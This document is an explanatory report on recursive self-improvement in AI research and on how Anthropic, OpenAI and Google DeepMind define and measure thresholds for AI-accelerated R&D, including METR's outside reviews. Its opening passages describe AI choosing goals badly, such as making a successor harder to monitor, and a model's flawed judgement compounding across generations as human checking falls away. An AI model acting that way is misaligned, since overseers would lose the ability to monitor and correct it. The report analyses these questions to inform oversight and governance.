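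If AI chooses the goals and chooses badly, it may do excellent work on something nobody wanted, such as making its successor more capable but harder to monitor. This is a new kind of mistake, different from carrying out a plan badly, which wastes time on something people wanted.

Giving up human checking is probably more dangerous. A general-purpose system can improve in one area while getting worse in another, so someone or something has to decide whether a new version is better overall. The Gödel machine would rely on proof, while AI companies rely on tests and human judgement, which can catch a fault before it reaches the next generation. If a model alone decides, a flaw in its judgement can pass to its successor, which then judges the following model. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way until people lose control.

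Removing people entirely also raises the possible speed of research. If 5 percent of the work still required humans, research could go at most 20 times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. If the human share fell to 1 percent, the limit would be 100 times. At zero, human working time would no longer set a limit, leaving computing power and training time as the constraints. Automating the last 1 percent could therefore matter more than automating the first 90, which alone could speed up research at most tenfold.

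This gives companies a reason to reduce human checking, which may disappear gradually. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect, and Claude models judged some of the results in "When AI builds itself". People can remain formally in charge while checking less and less. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that people will overrule a superhuman AI's arguments about an even more capable AI if experienced judges defer to a simple program. Whether people check the results is therefore a difference in kind, but one with many borderline cases.

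### Has the loop already begun?

Some people think RSI is already under way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have "for years" used one generation of models to write code for the next. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) said in May that the process "may already be underway", with humans still in the loop. A commenter on the forum post about easy and hard RSI called RSI a continuum and asked how far out of the loop humans need to be "for it to fully count".

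Thickstun and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. He offered his account as a "more grounded" alternative to fears of a runaway superintelligence, since earlier attempts to have models improve AI had brought only minor gains. OpenAI used its "early signs" to argue for urgent federal action. The fact that models help build models does not by itself support either conclusion. For decades, programmers have used one version of a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, to build the next version, and this has not led to a takeoff. But a loop that has run slowly for years may still speed up as AI does more of the work.

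In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. When engineers use one Claude model to help build another, the first model doesn't change. If the "self" is Anthropic as a whole, including staff and models, then it has been improving itself for years. Yudkowsky's readers made the same point about the computer industry in 2008. If the "self" is a model acting alone, recursive self-improvement hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to create "itself" blurs this difference, because early versions helped people to produce later ones.

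Salvaggio also doubts that progress on coding will carry over to the rest of research. Developers train models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, such as coding. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from human papers that were not yet published. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they failed to recognise when an approach had stopped working and to start again. Anthropic's 97 percent result doesn't contradict him, because people had given those agents a score to maximise.

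He is less convincing when he compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down. Training a model and measuring its performance gives the AI new information, much as an experiment does for a human scientist. The comparison works better for judgements that no test can check, because the AI would rely on its own opinion.

Others see the talk of RSI as partly marketing. *RSI Is the New AGI* collected reactions to Anthropic's article in June. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, found "some marketing" in it, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The analyst Michael Spencer noted that investors had just put very large sums into start-ups built around the idea. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of an automation company, cited shortages of data and computing power as obstacles. Brundage and the UCLA lecturer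 Arun Rao were also sceptical.

Companies gain from appearing close to RSI, and Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when he wrote. But Anthropic published several caveats that weaken its own figures, and Conitzer wonders whether any company would advertise a product by stressing how much damage it might do. The larger problem is that nearly all of these figures come from inside the company, so outsiders can't check them. The charge of marketing fits the wide use of the term better than it fits the figures, because the term gives a dramatic name to something that had been going on for years.

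### Disagreement about what RSI would lead to

Agreeing on a definition would not settle which precautions to take. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group was asked to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. One invited member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

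The group soon found that it had to clarify what RSI meant. Its members asked whether the term applied if people still did some steps, which Conitzer thinks is already the case, or if people only supplied hardware and approved proposals. But he believes they disagreed more deeply about what would happen next. The process might fizzle out. If it did not, he distinguishes three outcomes that people seemed to have in mind:

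- AI much like today's but far better at things such as hacking and mathematics, which still acts mainly through computers.
- AI that also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but reasons in ways people can follow.
- AI that understands the world so differently that people could not give it useful feedback, much as a dog could not advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

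Better cybersecurity would help with the first of these but do little about the third. Conitzer doubts that anyone has good grounds for ruling out the third while expecting the second. He argues that there is no clear framework for such questions, and he wants one before anybody goes ahead. His evidence comes from a single group of people, most of whom were already worried about RSI, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is. But it shows that even people with similar concerns can be preparing for very different events.

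One possible way around the problem is to have AI do the alignment research too, so that safety keeps pace whatever happens. Conitzer accepts that AI can help, but considers fully automating this work a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people do, and they would have to get it right without knowing which outcome they were preparing for. OpenAI says its planned automated researcher will work on alignment under human supervision. That would answer Conitzer's objection as long as the supervisors can understand the research well enough to reject it.

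## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic uses "RSI" only for AI that designs and builds its own successor. Its safety policy has to apply well before that, so the policy sets a threshold for AI R&D that depends partly on how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic introduced this threshold in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. By November 2026, the company was telling investors it might meet the threshold soon, while a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR argued that it already had.

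### From a junior researcher to a factor of two

The first edition of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), came out in September 2023 and had no threshold for AI research. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one of that edition's triggers was a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt autonomously. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and preparation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not need those safeguards.

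Version 2.0, which made that change, also added the AI R&D threshold. A model would cross it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the growth of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In March 2025, version 2.1 split these into two thresholds. An evaluator can compare a model with a junior employee by giving both the same work, but has to measure acceleration from past progress or forecast it. A company could also automate its junior research jobs without speeding up much if a shortage of computing power held it back.

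Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company stopped relying on tests that its board had approved in advance, because its best tests changed too often. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, but it also let staff choose the evidence for their own case.

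Under an edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the matching safeguards were in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready.

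Version 3.0 replaced most of this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Karnofsky, who developed the idea of if-then commitments, advocated the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did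 not make similar ones.

| Version | What Anthropic had to assess | Who judged | What crossing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Company leaders, using an internal report on capabilities | Stronger safeguards before further training or deployment |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | As before | Separate safeguards for each threshold |
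| 3.0 and 3.1 (February and April 2026) | Whether AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned safeguards and public risk reports, with delay only in some competitive situations |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Whether AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or progress had doubled, plausibly because of AI | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, with outside review of heavily redacted reports |

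The comparison with a human worker has become much more demanding. In 2024, being able to replace one kind of junior employee was enough to meet it. Under version 3.4, the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. AI would probably transform research long before then, so the other condition, acceleration, is likely to be met first.

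### What "double" means in version 3.4

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two normal years' progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one (9 × 2).

Progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines, both of which exclude significant help from AI. One is the rate Anthropic would expect now, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

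The July revision clarified that AI does not meet the threshold just by doubling the pace of progress compared with a world without AI, which earlier wording had left open. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped with research. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the index would now rise by only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI it rises by 12. AI has doubled the pace, yet progress is only 20 percent faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because progress might then simply continue at the same rate. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

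This reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect an accelerating loop. But it excludes cases where AI does much of the research and people have begun to depend on it, which brings its own risks. The change also made the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic introduced it only five weeks before publishing a report in which the factor of two mattered a great deal.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

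Anthropic's first judgement under the 2026 policy relied mainly on staff opinion. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart, so the company turned to a survey of 16 staff members.

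METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the survey worked. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The result would therefore have been the same whether all sixteen respondents put the chance at 45 percent or near zero.

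Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that the company had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Staff also read in the survey's opening line that their answers would help rule the next level of safeguards in or out.

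In May 2026, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR had its own test results for the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so it supports the company's conclusion much better than it supports the way the company reached it.

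METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had mainly tried to rule out full automation. Even without full automation, progress might speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the research direction. The survey could not detect such a speedup because its questions were about replacing a person.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By April, Anthropic was reporting on acceleration directly. It wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. It did not publish how it reached this judgement.

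Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic kept the risk from automated R&D at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

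*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on METR's later review to compare Anthropic's public statement with the private version, which was much less clear-cut. Anthropic had said publicly that research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but gave no indication of that possibility.

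METR, which had access to the private report, used its figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". The calculation used only one indicator, so it does not replace the company's overall estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below two, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

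METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

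### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica notes that the team also studied employee surveys but lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

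METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

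The figure had risen as newer models entered the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces it from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He argues that data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. This is a serious problem for outside monitoring, because the public could not test the models that showed the acceleration most clearly.

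METR also had to consider what was causing the acceleration. One explanation, other than AI speeding up research, is that Anthropic trained larger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, describes this as possible because leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger tier. If so, progress might later slow again. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the overall acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

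Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially in a report about the dangers of moving too fast. METR could share its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

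The public can see the estimated speed of progress, but Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The threshold in version 3.4 depends partly on what caused a doubling and whether the acceleration is likely to grow, and the public mostly has to trust METR's judgement on both.

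### Code, researchers and progress

"Twice as fast" can refer to several quantities, whose values at Anthropic differ greatly. After Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated what this implied for research. His note, written around the middle of the year, gives his own view, which some of his colleagues disagree with.

Kwa starts by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output is then multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. He calls this multiplier "researcher uplift". An uplift of 2.8 is like researchers working 2.8 times as fast at everything.

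The estimated uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers will shift their time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to speed up each hour of coding far more than eightfold, which would free many hours for other tasks. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, so a smaller speedup per hour explains the same output.

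The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, though that figure was very uncertain. Correcting for this would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. His central estimate is about 2.5.

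Overall research speeds up less than the researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Holding computing power constant, Kwa calculates the research speedup as researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. He thinks that would essentially require AI to automate more than 90 percent of coding.

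Self-reported productivity gains should be interpreted carefully. Under the same formula, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would imply a research speedup of about 2.1, enough to put the company over the threshold. Yet Anthropic wrote in April that it was well short of doubling. One possible explanation, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that staff may produce four times as much of something without gaining as much as they would from doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes a true fourfold speedup as very unlikely.

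In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress and asking how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version. Anthropic's example shows the first step. If computing power still triples each year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to produce an 81-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one year.

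Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she estimates a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to around ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold uplift, which roughly matches her estimate. Their reports are weak support for it, since METR once found that developers believed AI had sped them up by 20 percent when it had slowed them by about 20 percent.

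Much of the gap between Kwa's figure of 3.5 and Cotra's figure of ten comes from a difference in what is doubling. If only algorithmic progress doubles in speed, a year in Anthropic's example brings a threefold gain in computing power and a ninefold gain in algorithms. Together these make a 27-fold gain, equal to one and a half years of normal progress. A company could therefore double the speed of its algorithmic research and still be well below a threshold defined by overall progress.

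Fast progress can also come from sources that the threshold deliberately excludes. In one of Kwa's examples, a company's computing power grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then be about five times as fast, but extra chips would account for most of the speedup, and AI would only just have doubled the pace. A threshold based on AI's contribution is useful for detecting a feedback loop, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can become.

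### How the baseline moves the result

Even if everyone agrees to measure overall progress, the result can fall on either side of two.

| Measurement | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public and internal models (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 |
| Lowest result from METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 |
| Highest result from METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
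| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |

A small change in the baseline can determine whether progress counts as having doubled. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025 and has risen by 19 points a year since, which gives METR's figure of 1.9. If the right baseline were 9.5 points, progress would have exactly doubled, while a baseline of 11 would put the acceleration at only about 1.7.

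The baseline may be too low or too high. METR used an average over 19 months, but version 3.4 refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so AI may also have contributed to progress during part of METR's baseline period. Removing that contribution would lower the baseline and increase the estimated acceleration.

The threshold may be harder to meet if progress is compared with the expected rate. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration from 10 to 19 points a year, other factors caused the remaining 1.8 points. Without AI, the index would then be rising by 11.8 points a year, and doubling that rate would require 23.6 points. On this reading, Anthropic's current rate is about 1.6 times the expected one, clearly below the threshold. The wording supports either interpretation, though Anthropic's separate condition that AI should plausibly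 account for a substantial part of the doubling would hardly be necessary if AI alone had to double the expected rate.

Version 3.4 also does not state whether "the pace of AI progress" means the progress of Anthropic's models or of the whole field. METR's estimates are 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the field. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the Anthropic-only trend could be the better guide. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the opposite concern, that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so inflate its scores.

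The index also has limits. Doubling the number of points gained each year matches Anthropic's definition only if every point on the scale represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities". Most benchmarks test work with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

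According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about possible risks early, so this may be more cautious than Anthropic's real view. But version 3.4 counts a doubling that the company observes *or expects*. If Anthropic expects progress to double soon, that part of the condition is arguably met already, though Anthropic could disagree because it said only that it "may" meet the threshold.

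Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She calls the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Her case is strongest on whether AI caused the acceleration, since the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. Her case is weaker on speed, because an estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and because in summarising the test she compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, not with the rate Anthropic would expect now without AI. The public evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but does not establish it.

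The number has made outside checking much more productive. In May, METR could show that a survey was badly designed, but it had no figure to compare with a limit. By November, it could calculate 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and object to the phrase "less than two". Nobody could have raised such a precise objection to a policy whose only test was whether acceleration was "significant". Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he had likewise credited the company for its August risk report, because he found that it revealed alarming information the company did not have to disclose.

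But Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on a risk report. They would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governance body, only if the case for going ahead relied heavily on comparisons with competitors. Anthropic did not specify an index, a baseline period or a rule for estimates whose margin of error includes two. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could defend either answer without disputing the data. It can also change the threshold, and has done so three times in 2026.

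None of this proves that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company gave a coherent reason for the July change. Brinsa notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down because AI was increasingly building its successors. A company that wanted to hide its acceleration would also be unlikely to have let METR study it for eleven weeks. But a policy that depends on the company's good faith gives outsiders little protection if the company stops acting in good faith.

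Declaring the threshold crossed would also have limited consequences. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and fund ambitious security research. It recommends much more for the industry, including a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Crossing the threshold would require outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, though METR has already reviewed the relevant part of two reports.

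The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such a case, and it must wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation applies if several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to do so.

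## The self-improvement thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's threshold depends largely on whether AI progress has doubled. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same risk, but neither uses doubling today. OpenAI's only ratio is five, and Google DeepMind gave examples of three and then two before removing the number.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), made AI self-improvement a separate category in April 2025, after previously treating it as part of "model autonomy". OpenAI separated the two because AI capabilities might accelerate quickly and in ways that are hard to track, with severe and possibly irreversible consequences.

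A model reaches the "High" level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls, the same ones it must apply to any model rated High for biological or cyber risks. If a model already has one of those ratings, the self-improvement rating would add no new safeguard. OpenAI treats High mainly as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need later.

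"Critical" means that a model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. The threshold is either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation of progress, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

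The fivefold test does not require full automation, because research could in principle run that fast while people still did a fifth of the work. But a superhuman research agent without enough chips might never produce a fivefold speedup. Accepting either sign is therefore sensible, although "recursively self-improving" can then describe two different situations.

OpenAI calls the fivefold test a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, models would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting it. A superhuman research agent should be noticeable sooner, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman" with a score or a comparison group.

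The two levels are also far apart. If an assistant doubled each researcher's output, research would go about 1.5 times as fast under the formula that METR's Thomas Kwa used for Anthropic. A fivefold speedup would require researchers to become about 19 times as productive. Anthropic's doubling lies between these two speedups, where OpenAI has no threshold.

OpenAI does not appear to have reworded either level since. In May 2026, it published a separate governance framework to address Californian and European rules, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

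### How Google DeepMind removed its number

Google DeepMind has one threshold for accelerating AI research and another for automating it. It introduced both in the first version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) and has changed their wording twice since.

| Version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs |
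| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can accelerate or has accelerated AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a competitive cost, compared with people using AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | Has accelerated AI progress substantially "from historical rates" | Can do everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at about the same cost |

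The change from three to two may not have lowered the threshold, because the first version referred to algorithmic progress and the second, from Google DeepMind (2025), referred to overall AI progress. In Anthropic's example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress exactly doubles the pace of overall progress.

The next revision, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), mattered more because it removed the twofold example and the dates, which were the acceleration threshold's only figure and only dated baseline. That is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's (2025) claim, in its announcement of that version, that it had "sharpened" its definitions of critical capabilities. The twofold figure was only an example, so it never strictly bound Google DeepMind, but outsiders could have used it to question a decision.

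The measured acceleration can depend heavily on the baseline period. Suppose that a capability index rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, by 15 points in 2025 and by 22 points in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate but less than 1.5 times the 2025 rate. If the baseline moves forward each year, steady acceleration may never look substantial.

In 2024 the threshold covered a model that "could" accelerate research, but it now covers one that "has been used" to do so. A newly trained model therefore can't meet the threshold until people start using it. Google DeepMind partly compensates with "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below the critical levels to give early warning.

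The automation threshold has become easier to meet on cost, since AI no longer has to be much cheaper than people. Its scope is unclear, because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. If one team is enough, automating a small group that tunes training software might meet the threshold. If it means every team, AI would have to replace all of Google's capability researchers, which comes close to full RSI.

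Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps both definitions word for word. It recommends a high level of security for a model that accelerates research and a higher one for a model that automates it. The company may decide that a lower level is adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. Before releasing either kind of model or using it internally for high-risk purposes, the company must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is under control). The framework lists automating AI research as an example of high-risk internal use, so this requirement applies to the feedback loop.

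But Google DeepMind does not require a safety case for further development. In 2024 it had planned to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready in time. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

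### What outsiders could check

| Threshold | Type | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Comparison with a human role | Output of engineers who publish their code |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research scientist | Comparison with a human role, used as a sign of full automation | Public tests of research ability, with no agreed pass mark |
| OpenAI, Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time | Ratio to a dated baseline | Speed of progress in released models |
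| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Ratio with no number or dated baseline | Whether progress has sped up, but not whether by enough |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Full automation of a team's work | Very little without Google's records of staff, tasks and costs |

OpenAI's fivefold test is the easiest to check from outside the company. Anyone can measure the gap between o1 and o3 on a public capability index, then see how long later models take to improve by the same amount. A result near five would be easy to notice, since METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9. But release dates depend on business decisions as well as research, and a company's best models may stay internal for months.

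Outsiders have more trouble identifying the cause of an acceleration. The research group Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration by fitting different curves to some of the past results and checking which best predicted the rest. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI progress has therefore already sped up "from historical rates", but the cause may have been people inventing a better way to train models. Google DeepMind's threshold requires the acceleration to result from the use of AI, and most of the evidence about that is available only to the company.

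Google DeepMind has a good reason for using its own research progress as evidence. With most dangerous abilities, an attacker might try harder than the company's testers to draw out what a model can do. But Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to put much more effort than it does into using AI for AI research, so its own experience should be a fair guide. Its internal data is therefore more informative than any benchmark, which also makes the public more dependent on what the company chooses to release.

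For OpenAI's High level, public code is a partial substitute. In another analysis, Epoch AI collected about 7,500 proposed code changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken a person. This method can show whether engineers on one product are producing more, but not whether researchers whose experiments never become public are. It also depends on the models' estimates being accurate.

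### What OpenAI has measured

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The same report has several measures of how much OpenAI's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI cautions that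 overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

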